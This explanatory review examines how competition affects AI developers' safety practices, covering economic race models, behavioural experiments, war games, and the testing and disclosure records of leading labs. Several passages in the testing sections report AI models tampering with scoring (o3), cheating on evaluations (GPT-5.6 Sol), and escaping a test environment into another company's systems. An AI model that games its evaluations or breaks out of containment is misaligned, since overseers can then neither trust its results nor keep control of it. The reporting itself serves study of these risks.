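Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, that each side would lose 400 in a disaster, and that the loser of the race gets nothing. A side that lets its rival deploy has a 20 percent chance of losing 400, an expected loss of 80. If it deploys first, it faces the same expected loss and pays 10, but has an 80 percent chance of winning the prize. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, as in the previous section's example of a firm joining a race, so deploying first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But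 deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 112.5.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in between. With a prize of 50, a side expects to lose 50 by going first and 80 by going second, so it goes first. If the loss from a disaster were 800 instead of 400, the bottom of the range would stay at 12.5 and the top would rise to 212.5, so the larger disaster would only widen the range of prizes for which both sides would deploy at a loss.

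Believing that one's own AI is safer than a rival's makes this worse. If one side believes that its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, deploying first lowers its expected disaster costs by 20. This saving exceeds the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AI had no commercial value. Tan's model thus provides a mechanism for the motive that Cowen attributes to AI executives.

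Tan considers two remedies. The first is a penalty for deploying an unsafe system, paid from money deposited in advance. To align each side's decisions with the interests of both, the penalty would have to be twice what each would lose in the disaster, or 800 in the example. Tan acknowledges that no one could deposit that much against a global catastrophe, but a penalty of 100 would still raise the prize needed to trigger deployment from 12.5 to 37.5. The second remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize, and in the example 47 percent would be enough.

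The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one side waits, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Neither side can therefore choose a future in which both wait. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins. There, cooperation is stable if the expected loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also wait together, which is the main reason that danger restrains them. Tan's result therefore applies best to a race in which neither side can see or influence what the other will do next.

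Even good monitoring would not fully remove the problem. Tan argues that if monitoring shows that a rival is years from deployment, the leader has time to be careful. If it shows that the rival is weeks away, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests that the side that is behind does not always take this gamble. In the model, when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

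### How much faster a race might go

None of these models is designed to estimate how many months might be lost to competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an illustrative estimate. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. They share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning it.

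Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs in order to maximize their joint profit. He then changes one incentive at a time:

| | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't improve the odds of the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
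| Each lab counts in full the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In this model, delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, neither the racing labs nor labs following the common rule would slow down. Slowing down also means giving up a lot of computing, since the full common rule nearly shuts down capability research. The version with a 12-month limit is much less drastic but still leaves an almost even chance of catastrophe.

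Risk is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls by 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward closes only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and each lab's disregard for some of the danger it adds reinforce each other. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together, so a much larger reduction in danger is needed to make up for any given loss in the contest.

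### Why the size of the contest effect is partly built in

Gan assumed that racing labs use 50 percent of their computing for capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. He did not measure how much of real labs' speed came from competition.

At that speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 8.3 percentage points, so a lab that chooses not to wait must have a strong reason to hurry. Impatience and the shared nature of the risk would explain turning down a reduction of up to 0.75 points. The only other reason to hurry in Gan's model is the contest, so it must account for the remaining 7.5 points or so. A real lab might have other reasons, such as loans to repay or pressure from a government, and the calibration would count their effects as effects of the contest.

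The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is also an input. Gan took it, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. When he lowers the chance to 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause of the gap.

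Below about 12 percent, no strength of contest fits the assumed speed, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make the labs go faster. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the figure for his model should be higher because it applies to a takeoff at full speed. That is reasonable, but competition's share of the blame then depends on how dangerous one already believes AI to be.

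Gan's calibration is poor evidence of how much of the haste at AI companies comes from competition. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, and they are more useful for comparing policies within that scenario.

### One lab's restraint, audits and open publication

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent on its own, its rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the improvement the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the improvement from a common rule of the same strictness. If one lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

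Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise by all three labs to go slowly would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep such a promise without a regulator. The results differ because each of Gan's labs chooses a single research share for the entire takeoff, so its rivals cannot punish it for breaking its word. Gan lists this as a limit of his model. In practice, whether a promise held would depend on whether the other companies found out about a breach and could respond before the offender gained a lasting lead.

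The same caution applies to his verdict on the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race. It could still reduce the risk if it led the labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the benefit would be lost because the labs would then race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. Gan's model does not cover how well the audits would work.

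Open publication, in contrast, could slow the race as much as the common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would be working from the same knowledge. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Its research would also advance every other lab and bring the danger closer, so it could no longer gain more from haste than it added to its own risk.

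This requires labs to publish all their research immediately. A delay of a few months would give the publishing lab a head start of that length, and keeping any research private would give it a reason to hurry again. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings without publishing their own. Today's releases of model weights are therefore very different from what he describes.

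### Whether rivals should know about each other

In the one-shot model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The two results seem to support opposite conclusions about whether developers should keep their capabilities secret.

The two models differ in what a firm can do with the information. Armstrong's teams can use it only to judge how much caution to give up, because they make no later decisions in response to how the others behave. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how far their rivals have advanced while they can still change speed. A firm can therefore go slowly without much fear that its rival will pull far ahead, and the rival knows that speeding up to take the lead would prompt a response.

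Even when decisions are final, knowing rivals' strength can lower the risk, as the previous section noted. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when disclosure shows they are far apart, and harder when it shows they are close. Publishing capabilities is therefore most worrying when the race is nearly tied.

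For AI companies, this suggests that publishing test scores differs from letting outsiders monitor how fast a company is developing new models. Scores show who is ahead at release, while monitoring can show whether a company is breaking an agreed speed limit before it has gained much from doing so. The two overlap, because anyone who can see a rival accelerate can also work out how close it is. Near the end of a race, that could set off the rush that Tan describes.

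Monitoring helps only firms that would slow down if they knew their rivals had done the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, when the hazard is below 0.02, each firm prefers to race even if it can see everything the other is doing.

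## Laboratory experiments on people placed in a race

The models in the last two sections show what firms would do if they calculated their own interests correctly. Experimenters can instead put people in a race, pay them according to the outcome, and see how often they take the dangerous option. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a playable version of the race model Han had earlier used to study regulation.

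### Safe or Unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and told them that each represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Players earned 2 units each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending.

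The player who had gone further then received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the round payments. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. The loser faced no risk and kept the round payments.

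Under these rules, it can be sensible to choose Unsafe against a rival who does the same, even when the risk is very high. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe is certain to lose the race and earns 5.4 units on average. Always choosing Unsafe as well yields 6.8 units, after allowing for the setback. If the rival always chooses Safe, always choosing Safe yields 59 units, compared with 12 for always choosing Unsafe. For maximum risks between about 52 and 92 percent, a player who had to pick one option for the whole race would do best to pick the same one as the rival, much like the firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

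### What the players did

The researchers preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and they expected Unsafe play to depend on a person's general appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

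Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent risk level after seeing these results, and Unsafe play rose to 64 percent at that level. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of participants, but not in the analyses that account for the pairing and for people's backgrounds. The researchers also ran the three risk levels at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants at the lowest level and 23 percent at the middle one, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in risk.

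After the main predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Their clearest finding was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also report that players who were ahead chose it less. The size of both effects depends on the statistical model. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. A coefficient of 0.607, for example, multiplies the odds by 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent.

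| Statistical model | Odds of Unsafe after the opponent's Unsafe choice | Odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has one fixed effect | 2.3 times | 1.07 times (not significant) |
| Effects depend on the last round's choices | 1.9 times | 0.79 times (not significant) |
| The same, allowing for the player's first choice | 1.8 times | 0.74 times (barely significant) |
| Preregistered model, with a separate baseline for each pair | 1.3 times (just short of significance) | 0.75 times (just short of significance) |

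The opponent's influence shrinks most in the last row, where the model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from reckless pairs staying reckless. But some pairs may have become reckless because their players copied each other early on, in which case the smaller figure leaves out some of that copying. The authors warn against reading any of these numbers as the causal effect of one move on the next.

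The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the last three rows, the effect of a lead applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If a player has just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the third model's coefficients add up to slightly more Unsafe play for each step the player is ahead. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later. Even the fullest model explains little of the variation in people's choices from round to round.

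### Four strategies

To explain the choices, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. As in Han's earlier race model, members of a simulated population tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random.

When members of the population nearly always imitate success, constant Unsafe play takes over if the maximum risk is 10 percent, the copier that opens with Unsafe takes over at 60 percent, and the copier that opens with Safe takes over at 90 percent. Constant Safe play does badly at every level because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, that single choice carries only a 10 percent risk. The copier that opens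 with Safe succeeds at 90 percent because, against a constantly Unsafe opponent, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it collects its round payments and never faces a setback.

This version of the model predicts people's behavior poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives its predicted rates of Unsafe play as 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels, while the participants' rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model fits better when imitation is very weak. In the best-fitting version, someone who sees another player earning 50 units more, which is half the prize, adopts that player's strategy 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers also chose the copying strategies after seeing that participants responded to their opponents. So the model shows how copying could keep Unsafe play going,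 but it adds little evidence that this happened.

### Experiments that vary the competition

Every participant in this experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A solo version with a guaranteed prize would have helped to isolate that effect. In a nine-round solo race at 60 percent risk, each Unsafe choice would add almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units, for an immediate gain of about 1 unit. Anyone who still chose Unsafe would have had a reason other than beating a rival.

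Many people may gamble whether or not they are competing. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) had participants decide when to stop a project that lost value on average. Continuing such a project can be worthwhile in a contest, in the hope of a lucky run, and participants did keep gambling. But they behaved similarly when the experimenters removed the contest incentives, which suggests that competition was not the main cause.

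*No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) varied how competitive a contest was while keeping the best strategy the same. In each of 15 rounds, students in Norway started with 100 points and could bet any of them in a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying out four times the bet. Whoever ended the round with the most points won a cash prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing because, in a group of four, a player who bets less than the other three wins whenever all three lose their bets. That happens 51 percent of the time, while a single bet pays off only 20 percent of the time.

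The average bet was 18 points with two contestants and 37 with four. It rose to about 51 when the four also learned each round how many points the winner had finished with. When a round's winner had a high score, the others bet more in the next round. Players responded similarly to an Unsafe opponent in the AI race experiment, but here they were often imitating someone who had just been lucky. Raising the lottery's payout from four to ten times the bet made almost no difference, which suggests that the students were not simply confusing points with money.

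This is the most direct evidence here that stronger competition makes people take more risks, although the comparison is complicated by the prize being twice as large in the groups of four, to keep average earnings equal. The students also made a mistake by gambling when it reduced their own chance of winning. In the race models, by contrast, a firm that understands its position might have reason to rush. If executives make the same mistake as the students, competition could lead to more haste than the models predict. But executives have far more time and advice, and some of the students learned. In one of the groups with the most competition, the share who bet nothing rose from less than a tenth in the first round to almost a third in the last.

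How a contest divides its prize also affects how much risk people take. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2019), participants could pay to improve their average performance, to make it more variable, or both. When the winner took everything, they spent heavily on variability. Offering three levels of prize reduced this spending, though imperfectly, because participants were slow to change their habits. The result gives some support to proposals for sharing the gains from AI, such as the windfall clause, although the prizes in the experiment were certain to be paid.

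### When somebody else bears the harm

All of these participants risked their own money. In the AI race experiment, a player's setback did not harm the rival, and a player who fell behind avoided the danger. A company that lost a race to build a catastrophic AI system would still be exposed to the danger, so caution may have been more attractive in the experiment than it would be in that kind of race. The experiment also leaves out harm to people outside the race.

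In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested on a much larger scale whether competition makes people behave worse toward others. They had 45 research teams each design two versions of an online experiment, one with competition and one without, and randomly assigned 18,123 people among the 90 versions. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured gifts to charity or to other participants.

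Competition made behavior slightly worse on average, by 0.085 standard deviations, which means the average person in the competitive versions behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile without competition. Results varied widely across the 45 designs. Eight found at least suggestive evidence of harm and two found some evidence of improvement. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimate, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. This variation is a good reason not to rely on any single experiment, including the one about AI.

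Competition could affect AI companies more than the small average suggests. Few of the designs resembled a choice between speed and other people's safety, and the participants had only small sums at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, for example, could earn a bonus of at most £5 and decided alone, within two minutes. An executive has much more to gain from haste but must also consider regulators, employees and a public reputation, which these experiments do not reproduce.

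### War games about AI

War games more closely represent the people who make such decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, teams usually represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game developed from a design described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), in which players could be the chief executive or head of the AI lab at Alphabet or Tencent. Players moved through a fixed tree of technologies, and a "world chaos" score tracked the instability that AI caused. The designers wanted to explore, among other things, what leads a developer to keep its research secret and whether governments would pay for the harm done by their national champions.

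TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the ban, but its effect on the odds was the moderator's judgment. Such games can reveal moves that a two-option experiment leaves out, but they are poor evidence that competition causes recklessness, because the players start in a race and there is no comparison group playing without one.

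The research organisation RAND runs more standardised exercises, including one that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants play senior US security officials who must advise the president during an AI crisis. RAND has run another scenario in the series four times, so researchers can check whether different groups react alike. But the players advise a government, so the exercises provide little evidence about how a company would trade speed against testing.

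Running enough games to compare races with and without a rival would be slow, because Intelligence Rising takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it had failed. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, and Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested several models on the Safe-or-Unsafe race. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's Gemini models 73 to 83 percent. People averaged 56 percent, but individuals varied far more than the runs of any one model.

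The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and the newer GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals, because the payments changed too. When everyone chose Safe, each player earned a third of a unit per round in a three-player race but lost a fifth of a unit per round in a five-player race.

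It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested only one model closely, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) points out that in open-ended war games, a language model may both choose what a country or company attempts and decide what happens as a result, so its assumptions can shape the whole outcome. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to guide policy without a safety case that others can audit.

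## Testing, disclosure and written safety commitments at the leading developers

Outsiders see an AI company's safety practice only through the reports it publishes, the policies it adopts, and what its staff and testers tell journalists. Competitive pressure might explain a short test or a late report, but so might faster tools, poor organisation or good reason to think the model harmless. Outsiders can show that competition was the cause only if someone who knew why the company hurried says so, or if the company puts it in writing.

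There is some evidence of competitive pressure in two launches before 2025. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing that soon produced threats against users and a declaration of love to a New York Times reporter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. His remark links the launch to competition with Google, but it doesn't show that competition caused the gaps in testing. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after giving its safety staff about a week for the final tests, according to the Washington Post. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's developer conference. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

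### How long OpenAI tested o3

OpenAI released o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, on 16 April 2025. Five days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

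People who knew the process, speaking anonymously, named rivals as the reason. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes one o3 tester from the same report who called the haste "reckless" but gave a slightly different explanation. The tester said OpenAI wanted the technology out faster because there was more demand for it. Such demand would also give a company without rivals a reason to hurry.

The two testing times are also hard to compare, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while "less than a week" was what some of o3's testers had. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had longer. OpenAI gave METR's testing time as 15 days in o3's system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks). METR wrote that it had three weeks, which matches if OpenAI was counting working days, and warned that a more thorough evaluation would probably reveal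 more. METR had received GPT-4.5 only a week before its release that February, so its testing time increased between the two models, while the newspaper's sources were describing a collapse.

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o3, saved before OpenAI had finished training the model, and saw only some of the company's internal results. It still found that o3 cheated in about 1 percent of attempts. In one task, which asked for faster code, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. The test was fairly short, and nobody knows what a longer one would have caught. A few more weeks of testing are most useful when a model is close to a threshold, as in biology, where OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

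The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had used only older, less capable models in tests that give a model extra training in a dangerous subject to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. OpenAI did test a version of o3 trained to answer unsafe requests, but this is less demanding than testing a model trained to answer them well. The day before o3's release, OpenAI published new safety rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that they no longer required tests of models with such extra training.

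OpenAI responded to the story by citing automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure rough proxies for a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

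A good automated test suite can do in days what used to take a company's staff much longer, so the drop in testing time from months to days overstates the loss of care by an unknown amount. Automated tests are weakest at finding dangers nobody has anticipated, which is where people with time to explore are most useful. OpenAI says it needs faster tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training. That explains how it can release more often but not why it chooses to, and competition may well be part of the reason.

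### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

In July 2026, several evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. The article presents these limits in the context of a race to market, but none of the testers it quotes cites a rival as the reason. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes the problem to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Because access is voluntary, a developer with no competitors could restrict it in the same way.

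Testing has become more difficult partly because models now score so well on routine hacking tests that evaluators need harder ones. Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, was asked to build one. To do so, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Some evaluators have gained better access to models, while others have had less time to test them. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. For its earlier evaluation of o3, METR had worked from an unfinished version. OpenAI has also given several other organisations direct access to its models' reasoning, and has let specialists in biology and hacking test models with and without safeguards.

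METR could not say with any confidence how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable, and another month of the same tests would not obviously have helped. It relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

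OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report. METR says the understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test and to publish has reason not to complain about how much time it was given, so the absence of complaints is weaker evidence that the time was adequate.

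The time developers take before releasing a model may also be becoming a poorer measure of their caution. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm happened during safety testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should therefore test models while they are still in training.

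### Late and missing safety reports

Disclosure is easier to check than testing, because anyone can compare the date of a model with the date of its system card.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks after release |
| xAI's Grok 3 | Early 2025 | None when Swan wrote, later in 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six pages after three weeks, a longer report in late June |
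| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | A card about as brief as Google's |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Detailed card at release |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Card on the day a limited preview began |

The Gemini case drew the most criticism because Google had pledged to publish safety reports. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised a report for every major public model more powerful than the best then available, including the safety tests and their results. Google made similar pledges under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points out that the White House pledge almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google advertised the model at release as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".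 On 2 April, Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The model card appeared two weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

The delay fit Google's own rule, set out in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), of publishing one detailed technical report per model family after the family becomes generally available. Until June, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), they asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it and to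 name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that checked its models. But it confirmed to TIME that it had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release.

Two outside experts attributed Google's late publication to competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the pressure to be first was greater than it used to be, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Neither had inside knowledge of the decision, and Google did not give competition as a reason in its statements.

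Nolan and Kahn also mention politics. Google had made its 2023 pledge to President Biden's administration. By the spring of 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that growth should come before safety. The government no longer seemed to want the reports it had asked for, so companies risked less by publishing late. Competition and political change both intensified in the same few months, and either would lead to late reports, so the dates alone can't show which was responsible.

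OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This reason was unrelated to rivals and consistent with OpenAI's promise, which covered only frontier models. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse. OpenAI could still have published a card, as Anthropic did in July 2026 for its new Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than its existing Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the results of the new model's safety evaluations.

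By 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI models set out what large developers should disclose. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit both. If companies now publish system cards more punctually, as with GPT-5.6, they may be doing so to comply with these rules. It would therefore be a mistake to credit a race to the top, in which good practice at one company pushes its rivals to match it.

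### Comparing companies over time

Journalists write about missing safety reports but seldom about those published on time, and worried insiders are more likely than others to contact a reporter. A collection of incidents can therefore make the industry appear to be getting worse when only the coverage has grown. A list of all major releases, with the days of testing, the date of the safety report and some measure of how close the nearest rival was, would correct for this. The available public sources are far too incomplete to compile one.

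METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of the organisation's evaluations. METR published 15 between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developers. The list includes no Google or Meta models and gives no testing times. METR published nine evaluations in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026, but it had meanwhile turned to broader exercises that assess the risks of AI inside the companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean it lost access.

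The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers around a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control. In the previous edition, in July, OpenAI had received a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

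On this measure, the leading companies are more careful than those behind them, and their grades did not fall during the year in which journalists reported most of the lapses. This is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. But graders can give more credit to a company that publishes more, and the leading companies are also richer and more closely watched. The index compares companies with each other and with an ideal, so it cannot show how careful OpenAI would be if Google were two years behind.

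A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept the White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average for 16 companies was only about half. Like the index, these scores depend on what companies had disclosed at the time. Even people inside a company may find it hard to tell whether it has kept its commitments. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

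### Clauses that tie caution to rivals

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers trigger which safeguards or delays. In these documents, companies themselves link their caution to the conduct of other developers. Most of the incidents lack such a document.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability would make an existing way of causing such harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability would create an unprecedented way of causing such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

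OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that adjusting its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

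OpenAI's argument is based on marginal risk, the danger that its model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, then refusing such help mostly sends attackers to the rival. This argument has some merit, but it depends on the two models being interchangeable. A second model without safeguards may be better or cheaper, or may remain available after the first has been withdrawn. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it would gain from the looser rules and is the one judging whether they add to the risk.

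*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the update. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that nothing it said about safety was fixed. Other specialists praised OpenAI for publishing the framework at all and for making its risk categories clearer. Despite his objections, Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated it.

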